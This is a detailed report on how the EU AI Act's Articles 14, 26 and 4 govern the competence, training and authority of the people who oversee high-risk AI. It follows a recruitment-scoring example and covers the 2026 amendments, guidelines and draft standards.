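# Competence, training and authority of human overseers under the EU AI Act

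## What the Act requires of the people who oversee AI, and from when

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on the development, sale and use of AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices, leaves most software alone, and applies many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 sets out this duty, and Article 14 covers what the system must allow its overseers to do.

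The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider is the organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the software firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act has no title for the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system, so this report calls them "overseers".

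In this report's running example, an invented company buys a recruitment system from a software vendor that scores every job application from 0 to 100. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The company receives 1,200 applications a month, or about 60 each working day. Its recruiters see the score beside each application and decide whom to interview.

### Which systems fall under the duty

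The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers a system that is itself a product under the product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device or a lift, or is a safety component of one, where those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. The Annex III list is closed, and only the Commission can amend it, by delegated act and under conditions set by the Act.

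Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example, and *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also includes CV filtering and candidate evaluation.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that promotes a tool for high-risk uses cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties. If the example company had used an ordinary chatbot, not sold for recruitment, to score applicants, it would have changed the tool's intended purpose. It could then have become a provider under Article 25(1), subject to all the duties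 of a provider under Article 14.

The European Commission states in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because having a person take the final decision does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to treat a system as not high-risk.

Article 6(3) makes a narrow exception, which lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions. The role people play can help show that the system's task is narrow and procedural, merely preparatory, or an improvement to work a person has already finished. Adding a requirement of human review is not enough, and the exemption is closed to any system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate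 personal aspects of someone, including performance at work. Scoring applicants on their CVs almost certainly meets this definition. The example system is therefore high-risk, regardless of how many recruiters oversee it.

The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, and its page for the document still presents a draft. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The passage on human involvement will probably remain in the final text, because it follows closely from the wording of Article 6.

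### Article 14: what the system must make possible

Article 14 sets one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet before it goes on the market, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks no passage as new or amended.

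Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. It is hard to call oversight effective if, for example, a recruiter sees a score and a "confirm" button but nothing on the screen helps her tell a sound score from a bad one.

Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In recruitment the main risk is discrimination. A system that marks down applicants with a gap for parental leave will do so 1,200 times a month, more consistently than any prejudiced recruiter could. The paragraph covers both proper use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as recruiters no longer opening applications scored below 50. It also puts particular weight on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements,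 such as those on data quality and accuracy.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A tool that rejects applicants by itself requires more oversight than one that sorts applications recruiters will read anyway. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system reaches the market. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a display of the parts of a CV that affected the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a recruiter reads every low-scoring application before anyone rejects it. The provider may use either kind or both.

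Paragraph 4 turns to the overseers. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. A recruiter would need to know, say, that the vendor tested the system only on CVs written in English and German.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on an output because a machine produced it. The Act singles out systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker, which is exactly the example company's arrangement.
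- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Does a score of 62 mean a 62% chance of a good hire, or that the applicant did better than 62% of the others?
- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. To override is to replace or reverse an output in a particular case.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state. For a scoring tool this presumably means that new applications wait for a human reader and do not vanish.

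These are different sorts of ability. Overriding and stopping are powers. A provider can supply the buttons, but only the employer can make them safe to press. The other three are matters of knowledge and attention, and the wording on automation bias is notably mild: overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency, and nothing in the paragraph requires that their awareness actually reduce it. (Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.)

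### Article 26: what the organisation must do

A provider can design a system with its overseers in mind, but it cannot hire, train or promote a deployer's staff. Article 26 gives that work to the deployer. Paragraph 2, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to "assign human oversight to natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must also have "the necessary support". None of the 47 recitals explaining the Digital Omnibus's changes describes a change to this duty.

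A natural person is a human being, so a second AI system that checks the first cannot fill the role. "Assign" implies a deliberate act, and oversight that falls to whoever happens to be at the desk is hard to describe as assigned. The overseer must also have competence, training and authority together. A recruiter with twenty years of experience but no training relevant to the system does not meet that requirement. Nor does a well-trained junior who may not change a score without her manager's signature, if the manager never looks at the file, because she lacks authority.

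Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with the system. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including those the provider identifies under Article 14(3), so the deployer has a legal duty to follow them. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to read every application scored below 40 before a rejection goes out, the example company must arrange for that, including in the weeks when applications double.

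Under paragraph 3, the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 do not limit the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The company may therefore assign the reading of low scores to one specialist or spread it over the whole team, and may do it daily or in batches. It may not drop the reading because it costs too much, since the freedom covers only how the measures are implemented. Paragraph 3 also preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, so compliance with the AI Act does not excuse a breach of data protection or employment law.

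If the provider's instructions describe oversight in a single vague line, the company's duty under paragraph 1 shrinks because there is little to follow. Its duty under paragraph 2 stays the same, since nothing in that paragraph makes the choice of competent people depend on what the provider wrote.

Article 14 governs how providers design their systems, and Article 26 governs how deployers staff oversight. Each is of limited use without the other, because even an excellent overseer can do little with a system that hides its reasons and has no override, and a well-designed override does not help someone who does not know when to use it. Neither article defines competence, training or authority, nor does Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions and includes one for AI literacy.

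Recital 91 comes closest to defining competence. Recitals explain a law and guide the courts in reading it, but impose no duties by themselves. According to recital 91, deployers should ensure that the people who implement the instructions for use and human oversight have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", and the training and authority to do those tasks properly. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of competence, such as knowing how to judge a job application. Article 4 contains a separate, weaker duty on AI literacy, which concerns all staff who work with AI.

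Recital 91 also ties competence and authority to the task, which for an overseer is mostly what Article 14(4) describes. On the most natural reading, "necessary" competence is whatever a person needs to understand, question, override and stop the particular system in the setting where it is used. The five abilities in Article 14(4) are then a starting point for the job description. The articles do not spell out that link, and a court could draw it differently. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement for the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26.

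### How the phrase moved from a recital into the law

The words "competence, training and authority" predate the duty. They appeared in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, but only in recital 48. That recital listed what the provider's oversight measures should guarantee "where appropriate", including that the system would respond to its human operator and that the overseers would have the necessary competence, training and authority. The passage survives almost unchanged as recital 73 of the final Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page reproduces the recital's opening. It was always an odd place for the idea, since a software vendor cannot guarantee how much authority its customer's staff have.

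The operative articles of the proposal contained no such duty. Article 29, which became Article 26, required deployers (then called "users") to follow the instructions and left them free to organise their own resources, but it set no standard for the people they chose as overseers. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a paper on public service organisations, found that the draft Article 14 put little emphasis on what overseers were responsible for when asked to perform meaningful oversight.

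In its negotiating position of December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, closed the gap by adding Article 29(1a), which required users to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This moved the phrase from a recital, where it concerned providers, into an article on deployers' duties. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had a similar result. Its Article 29 required deployers, to the extent that they exercised control over the system, to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. Parliament also amended Article 14(1) to require that overseers have sufficient AI literacy and "the necessary support and authority".

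The final text of 2024 takes the Council's sentence and adds "support", which appears to come from Parliament's Article 14. It drops "properly qualified" and "resources". The loss of "resources" is weak evidence for a deployer who wants to argue that lawmakers considered and rejected a duty to fund oversight. Compromise texts drop words for many reasons, and it is hard to see what "necessary support" could mean if it never included the time or tools to do the job. The loss of "properly qualified" may matter more in practice, since the Act now does not suggest that an overseer needs a diploma or certificate.

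### When the duties begin

None of this binds deployers yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that date days before it arrived. According to recital 40 of the amending regulation, this was because the technical standards and guidance meant to help organisations comply were delayed, and national authorities were set up late. The standards are still delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

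| High-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities, already on the market when the rules start | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

This timetable largely no longer applies to machinery. The Digital Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to Section B products. The Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Under Recital 42, it should carry over the design requirements, including Article 14, and four other articles, but Article 26 is not among them. The law may therefore require a factory's AI-controlled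 press to be designed so that a person can oversee it, but have no equivalent rule on that person's competence, unless workplace safety law supplies one.

Article 111(2), as amended, also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems, the date is now 2 December 2027. (The draft classification guidelines still give the old date of 2 August 2026.) Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

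Recital 39 of the amending regulation applies the exemption to a system's type and model, not to each individual copy. If the example company's vendor lawfully sold its first copy in 2026, it can therefore sell the same design to new customers in 2029 under the old rules. Those customers would also seem to have no duty under Article 26(2), because the Act counts deployers among "operators", although the recital discusses only the provider's obligations.

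It is less clear how long a vendor can stay exempt. The article refers to "significant changes", while the recital in one place requires the design to remain unchanged. Neither specifies how to treat a scoring model that the vendor retrains every few months. The example company cannot settle this without getting the date of the first sale and a record of later design changes from its vendor. In the example, the vendor rebuilds its scoring model in early 2028, and Article 26 applies to the company in full from then on.

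## The AI literacy duty for all staff

Article 26 will not bind deployers until December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers organisations that provide or use any AI system, high-risk or not. In the example company, it therefore concerns the marketing assistant who drafts adverts with a chatbot as well as the recruiters who see the scores. Article 4 requires far less than Article 26(2), and the Digital Omnibus reduced its requirements further in July 2026.

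Article 3(56) defines AI literacy for affected persons as well as for providers and deployers, and what each of them needs to know depends on their rights and obligations under the Act. For example, a recruiter has to know how far she can trust an AI system's score, while a rejected applicant may only need to know that the system scored their application. However, Article 4 gives the recruiter's company a duty only towards the people who work with AI on its behalf, so it does not require the company to teach applicants about AI.

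### How the duty changed in July 2026

The EU AI Office (2025), the Commission's body for implementing the Act, reprinted the original Article 4 in its first collection of company practices. Under that version, organisations that provided or used AI had to take steps, "to their best extent", so that their staff and others who operated AI for them had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The words "to their best extent" made this a duty of effort, so a company that did what it reasonably could had complied even if a few employees learned little. The company still had to consider whether its people had reached a sufficient level.

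The new text, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. Companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take measures that could plausibly help their people learn, but an authority can no longer fault them simply because those people have not learned enough.

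The Commission had wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty altogether. Its Digital Omnibus proposal, which data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* dates to November 2025, would instead have required the Commission and member states to encourage companies to act. Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to keep the duty mandatory but lower the standard to "supporting the improvement of AI literacy", according to the compliance blog Annexa (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise along those lines on 13 May. Paragraph 2 of the final text keeps part of the Commission's idea by requiring the Commission and member states to support companies' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized firms.

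The European Parliament and Council give three reasons in recital 8 of the amending regulation. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer. Data indicated that the duty added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Parliament and Council also say that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal requirements and penalties.

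The recital does not identify the data, so it is hard to judge how heavy the burden was. The third reason is a strange one for weakening the duty, because the duty was meant for firms that do not already prioritise AI literacy and adds little burden for those that do.

In the Netherlands, members of the D66 party questioned the Commission's version, asking how the government weighed the shift of responsibility for literacy from companies to governments, according to a lower house document (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The shift might be a concern because the employer picks the tool and knows who uses it, whereas a ministry can offer a free course but cannot give a recruiter time off work to take it.

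The final text largely addresses that concern because companies still have the duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration, but AI Campus, a German learning platform, offers courses on Article 4 and so has an interest in keeping the duty.

The lower standard is harder to defend, but the old one was not working well either. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Interface, 2026) cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that researchers had built the validated tests for students and the general public and had checked few of them beyond basic validity. In an earlier version of the brief, Interface also complained that neither the Act nor the Commission had defined "sufficient". The old standard therefore gave companies no clear target. This is a fair reply to the critics, although lawmakers could also have responded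 by defining the target.

### What a deployer still has to do

The duty covers a deployer's staff and any "other persons" who operate or use AI systems for it. In the July 2025 version of its *AI Literacy* questions and answers, the European Commission describes these others as people broadly within the organisation's remit, such as a contractor, a service provider or a client. If the example company brings in agency recruiters every September to help with graduate applications, it has to consider their AI literacy too. The Commission leaves open whether the contract with the agency must require proof of training, since that depends on the system and its risk, but it expects a contractor's people to have the same skills for a task as employees would.

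The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, confirms in its *AI literacy* guidance that the duty applies to companies of any size, including those that use only a general-purpose chatbot. The Commission says that staff who use ChatGPT to write adverts or translate should know about its specific risks, such as hallucination, where a model makes things up.

When choosing its measures, the company must take into account the factors listed in Article 4: people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The last factor matters most in the example. The recruiters need more AI literacy than the marketing assistant because an error in a score can lose an applicant a job, while an error in an advert causes the company some embarrassment.

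Beyond these factors, the company has considerable freedom. Neither the Commission nor the Bundesnetzagentur requires a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The Commission also states that Article 4 does not require companies to measure what employees know. That answer predates the amendment, but it must apply even more strongly now that the law no longer requires a sufficient level of AI literacy.

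In 2025 the Commission said that relying on the instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, might often be "ineffective and insufficient". A company could now argue that handing out a manual supports literacy, if only a little. That argument would be weak for a scoring tool that affects 1,200 applicants a month, because the measures must fit the context and the people affected.

The Commission would normally treat someone with a degree or experience in AI development as AI-literate without further action, but it still wants the employer to check whether that person knows the particular system, its risks and the relevant law. For example, a data scientist who has never hired anyone may not recognise discrimination in recruitment.

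The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies to document their training and awareness work without certifying anyone's competence. This advice is sound for Article 4, which national market surveillance authorities enforce, but applying it to overseers would be a mistake.

### Guidance from before and after the amendment

Most published guidance on AI literacy dates from 2025, when the law still required a sufficient level of it. Much of the guidance remains useful because the people covered and the factors to consider have not changed, but its statements about what companies must "ensure" are out of date.

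The Commission first published its questions and answers on 7 May 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025). They set out four minimum steps for a company: give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of the systems it uses, and then build its measures on that analysis. The Commission updated the page on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect, so older copies may be out of date.

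The Commission has also used two surveys to collect examples of what companies do. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* (2025) lists more than 40, including formal courses, workshops and peer learning. One comes from the AIR Institute, which has promoted literacy through an EU digital innovation project since 2023 (European Digital Innovation Hubs, 2025). In its *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), the European Commission warns that copying a practice gives no automatic presumption of compliance, and that it has neither endorsed nor evaluated any of the practices.

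The amended Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply on the Act's single information platform, a Commission website. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Article 4 sets no deadline for either. The Bundesnetzagentur, which revised its guidance after the amendment, lists the Commission's webinar, collection, and questions and answers as available support, but no new examples or Board recommendations.

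The recommendations may not help companies much even when they arrive. They are meant to support the Commission and member states, and recital 8 suggests drawing on two competence frameworks, one for citizens and one for primary and secondary schools, neither of which was designed for someone like a recruiter using a scoring tool. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), on conclusions the Council approved on 19 November, is broader still, covering citizens' AI skills at all stages of life.

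National authorities give more practical guidance. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends three "cornerstones". A company should first identify who uses which systems, for what purpose and with what risks. It should then design suitable measures, with goals and named responsibilities. Finally, it should keep records, evaluate the measures, and repeat or change the training as systems change. The regulator suggests that training start with the basics of data and AI, move on to the company's own systems and their legal classification, and finish with content for particular roles. These recommendations are not binding, but the regulator warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm, so it recommends keeping good records.

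The Dutch data protection authority published two guides before the amendment. The second, *Building further on AI literacy*, has four steps, which the compliance site SAIG (2026) lists as identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. Like the German approach, it starts from the systems the company uses and ends by checking whether the measures worked. The Dutch guide makes setting objectives a separate step, while the German regulator includes objectives in the design of measures and puts more weight on records. A company that followed the Dutch steps under the old law has little reason to start again, because measures with a clear objective are the easiest to defend as "support".

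Some national pages may be misleading. For example, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reproduces the Commission's earlier answers, including the statement that companies should ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

| Guidance | Date | Version of Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's collection of practices | 4 February 2025, revamped 19 November 2025 | Old |
| Dutch authority's first guide | Before 27 October 2025 | Old |
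| Commission's questions and answers | 7 May 2025, updated 27 July 2026 | Old, then updated |
| Dutch authority's second guide | 27 October 2025 | Old |
| Bundesnetzagentur's guidance | After the amendment | New |
| Commission's practical examples | No deadline | New |
| AI Board's recommendations | No deadline | New |

### Why literacy training does not make an overseer

Article 4 requires a company to take measures, while Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority". Lawyers distinguish a duty of means, which a person meets by making the right effort, from a duty of result, which requires the outcome itself. Article 4 is now plainly a duty of means. Article 26(2) is much closer to a duty of result, at least for competence, because it specifies what overseers must have when they do the job. If a company trains an overseer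 well and she still does not understand the system, the company has not assigned oversight to someone with the necessary competence.

Article 4 now states that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy, but this probably does not relax the competence requirement for overseers. A deployer might argue that it does, because recital 91 explains an overseer's competence as including "an adequate level of AI literacy". However, the sentence in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", which refers to the duty in that article, and the Digital Omnibus left the duty in Article 26(2) unchanged. The reasons in recital 8 also fit overseers badly. Bringing every employee up to a set level may burden a small firm, but Article 26(2) concerns only the people to whom the firm gives a particular and consequential task. Article 26 does not apply yet, so no court has had occasion to rule on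 the argument.

The Commission made a similar distinction in its 2025 answers. It said Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that staff have enough training to handle the system and ensure human oversight, and concluded that the instructions for use would not be enough. The think tank Interface proposes a separate tier for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. It suggests training records and a written rationale for most users of AI at work, and a documented assessment of competence for overseers, reviewed at least once a year or whenever the system changes. The Act does not require these documents, but the proposal rightly directs the extra effort to overseers.

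Suppose the example company gives all its staff a two-hour course on AI. Its recruiters, including those from the agency, get another hour on the scoring tool's purpose, the risk of discrimination and whom to call if something looks wrong. The company records attendance and repeats the course every year. It has considered what its people know, how they use the system and whom the system affects. The company very likely satisfies Article 4.

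In early 2028, when Article 26 starts to apply to the company, it assigns oversight to a recruiter who attended every session. She believes that a score of 62 means a 62% chance of a good hire, although according to the vendor's instructions it means that the applicant did better than 62% of the others. She also does not know that the vendor tested the system only on CVs in English and German. About 60 of the 1,200 applications each month include a CV in Polish, and because most of them score below 30, she concludes that the Polish applicants are weak.

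The company can produce the overseer's training attendance record, which may be all it needs under Article 4. The record does not help much under Article 26(2), because she cannot interpret the output or recognise an anomaly, two of the abilities Article 14(4) requires of an overseer. The company has to teach her or assign someone who already knows how. Article 26(2) does not require her to catch every bad score, and even a competent overseer will miss some, but she could have caught the ones she missed only by luck.

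The company could also make the opposite mistake by hiring an excellent overseer with full authority over the system and giving the other recruiters no training, on the grounds that she will catch their errors. She would have the competence that Article 26(2) requires, but the company would breach Article 4 because the other recruiters use the scores every day.

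## What official guidance and draft standards add

The Act does not specify how much competence, training and authority the example company's overseers need. The European Commission, the European standards bodies and Spain's AI supervisor have begun to interpret the oversight duties. Much of their work is unfinished, and most of it concerns system design, so it helps the company's software vendor more than the company.

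### The Commission's guidelines

On 4 December 2025 the Commission announced the guidance it planned to develop during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which should cover Article 14, and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which should cover Article 26.

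Neither set appears to have reached a public draft by early December 2026. In its May draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission (2026) promised only that guidelines on requirements and obligations would follow "in the future". The newsletter HumanXAI (2026) reports that the Commission also invited suggestions for them in its May consultation, so it has started to collect material.

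The Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so they will very likely appear, but they may be late. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, and even if it keeps to its current plan, finalising the draft will take more than seven months. At that pace, a draft on deployers' obligations would have to appear by about April 2027 to become final before Article 26 starts to apply in December 2027.

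Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking feedback until 15 January 2027. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires deployers to describe how they will implement human oversight. Deployers will therefore have to put their oversight arrangements in writing and send the assessment results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance.

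Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The example company is an ordinary private employer, so it falls outside Article 27. It could still use the template to help describe its oversight.

Final guidelines on Article 26, like the classification guidelines, would not bind the courts. They would still matter in practice, because a national authority would find it awkward to penalise a company for following the Commission's recommendations.

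### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it. But if the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove conformity.

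In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act before deciding whether to cite it. Each cited standard has an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, which shows how far the presumption of conformity extends.

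According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. They have completed only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management.

EN 18286 is a standard for quality management systems, the documented procedures through which an organisation controls its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica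 la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The example company can reasonably ask whether its vendor follows EN 18286, since a vendor with orderly procedures is more likely to write usable instructions and tell customers when the scoring model changes. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard on AI management systems, is not a substitute. The Commission concluded that the older standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's, and Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards.

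None of these standards gives a deployer a presumption that it has met Article 26(2). In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission links the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The presumption may extend slightly further, because Smith expected EN 18286 to bring one for Article 17. But it is unlikely to cover a deployer's choice of staff, because all ten areas in which the Commission requested standards concern AI systems, their providers or the assessment of their conformity.

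Suppose the vendor follows a future harmonised standard on human oversight. An inspector who thinks the tool's override button is badly designed would then have to prove that it fails Article 14. But if the inspector finds that the company's overseer cannot interpret a score, the vendor's presumption of conformity gives the company no defence.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The most important standard for Article 14 will be prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework, Part 3: Human oversight*, which is still a draft. JTC 21 first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, but later moved oversight to a separate part.

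The British issue of the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. The German standards body, DIN, issued its version on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The committee revises the draft after considering the comments, so the published standard may differ a good deal from it.

About three months passed between the adoption of EN 18286 and its citation. If the oversight standard takes roughly as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by early September 2027 for the presumption to be available when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December.

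DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the committee thought a provider should deal with, but not how strict the clauses are. The draft calls overseers "designated persons". Its longest chapter starts with risk management, then covers types of oversight measure, automation bias, the interpretation of outputs and the functions for intervening.

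A buyer can already turn the headings in DIN's published contents list into questions for a vendor. The questions below illustrate this for the example company and do not come from the draft's clauses.

| Subject in the draft's contents list | Question the company could ask its vendor |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long does a recruiter have to change a score before a rejection goes out? |
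| Overload and conflict | How many applications can one recruiter check properly in a day? |
| Review of oversight assignments | Which changes to the system should make us reconsider who oversees it? |
| Deployer-implemented measures | Which checks do you leave to us, and why did you not build them in? |
| Testing for automation bias | Have you tested whether recruiters follow wrong scores, and what happened? |
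| Training material for designated persons | What do you supply, and do you update it with each new model? |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state | Can a recruiter undo a rejection that the system has already sent? |

Some of these subjects go further than Article 14. Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, but the draft also has a heading on testing for it, which suggests that the committee did not think a warning in the manual was enough. Article 14 covers overload only implicitly, as part of what makes oversight "effective". Overload is a danger for the example company, whose applications double every September while its recruiters' working hours stay the same.

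The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In recruitment, a retrospective review might involve rereading a sample of rejected applications every month. An alert might go off when the average score for applicants from one university suddenly drops. Continuous monitoring suits a machine that can injure someone within seconds better than a tool that ranks CVs. Another heading covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time.

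Like Article 14 itself, the standard is mainly for providers, but it affects deployers indirectly. The draft has a section on measures that the deployer will implement, including the conditions for them, limits on residual risk and notifications. A later section covers the instructions for use. Because deployers must follow those instructions, they may have to carry out checks that come from the standard.

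The heading on residual risk may be the most valuable for deployers. A vendor has an incentive to leave a difficult problem in the tool and tell customers to have a human watch for it. If the final standard limits how much risk a provider can pass on, a deployer's recruiters will have fewer of the vendor's faults to catch.

Companies looking for a definition of a competent overseer probably won't find one. The only heading on competency concerns the people who manually review remote biometric identifications, such as matches from a camera that searches a crowd for a face. This is probably because Article 14(5) requires the provider's measures to ensure that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority verify each identification. The reviewers' competence is therefore part of the design requirement for those systems, whereas for a recruitment tool, competence is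 part of the deployer's duty under Article 26(2), which the Commission did not ask the committee to cover.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for oversight because the committee's choices can determine what recruiters do in their daily work, and few rejected applicants will have known that they could comment on a draft.

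ISO and IEC have been developing separate guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105. It was still in development in 2025, so a company should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue before relying on it. As a guidance standard, it makes recommendations but sets no requirements, so a company cannot strictly "comply" with it. It would also create no presumption of conformity under the Act unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it. Deployers will probably use it as a source of ideas, since prEN 18229-3 is mainly about what providers build.

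### The Spanish guide to Article 14

*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a free, non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Its examples are an automatic system that proposes how much aid a family should receive and a smart insulin pump whose doses a doctor approves. The guide, dated 10 December, came out of the pilot for Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out the rules with help from the authorities. AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus, and the December edition still refers to the older, wider draft standard.

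AESIA reads paragraph 1, on effective oversight, as requiring a system that people can understand and an interface that lets them monitor it in use. The interface should suit each group of users. Officials who grant aid should be able to see in plain language how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families receive similar proposals, while technicians need the same information in technical form. AESIA also wants the system to explain to families why it turned them down and what would have changed the result.

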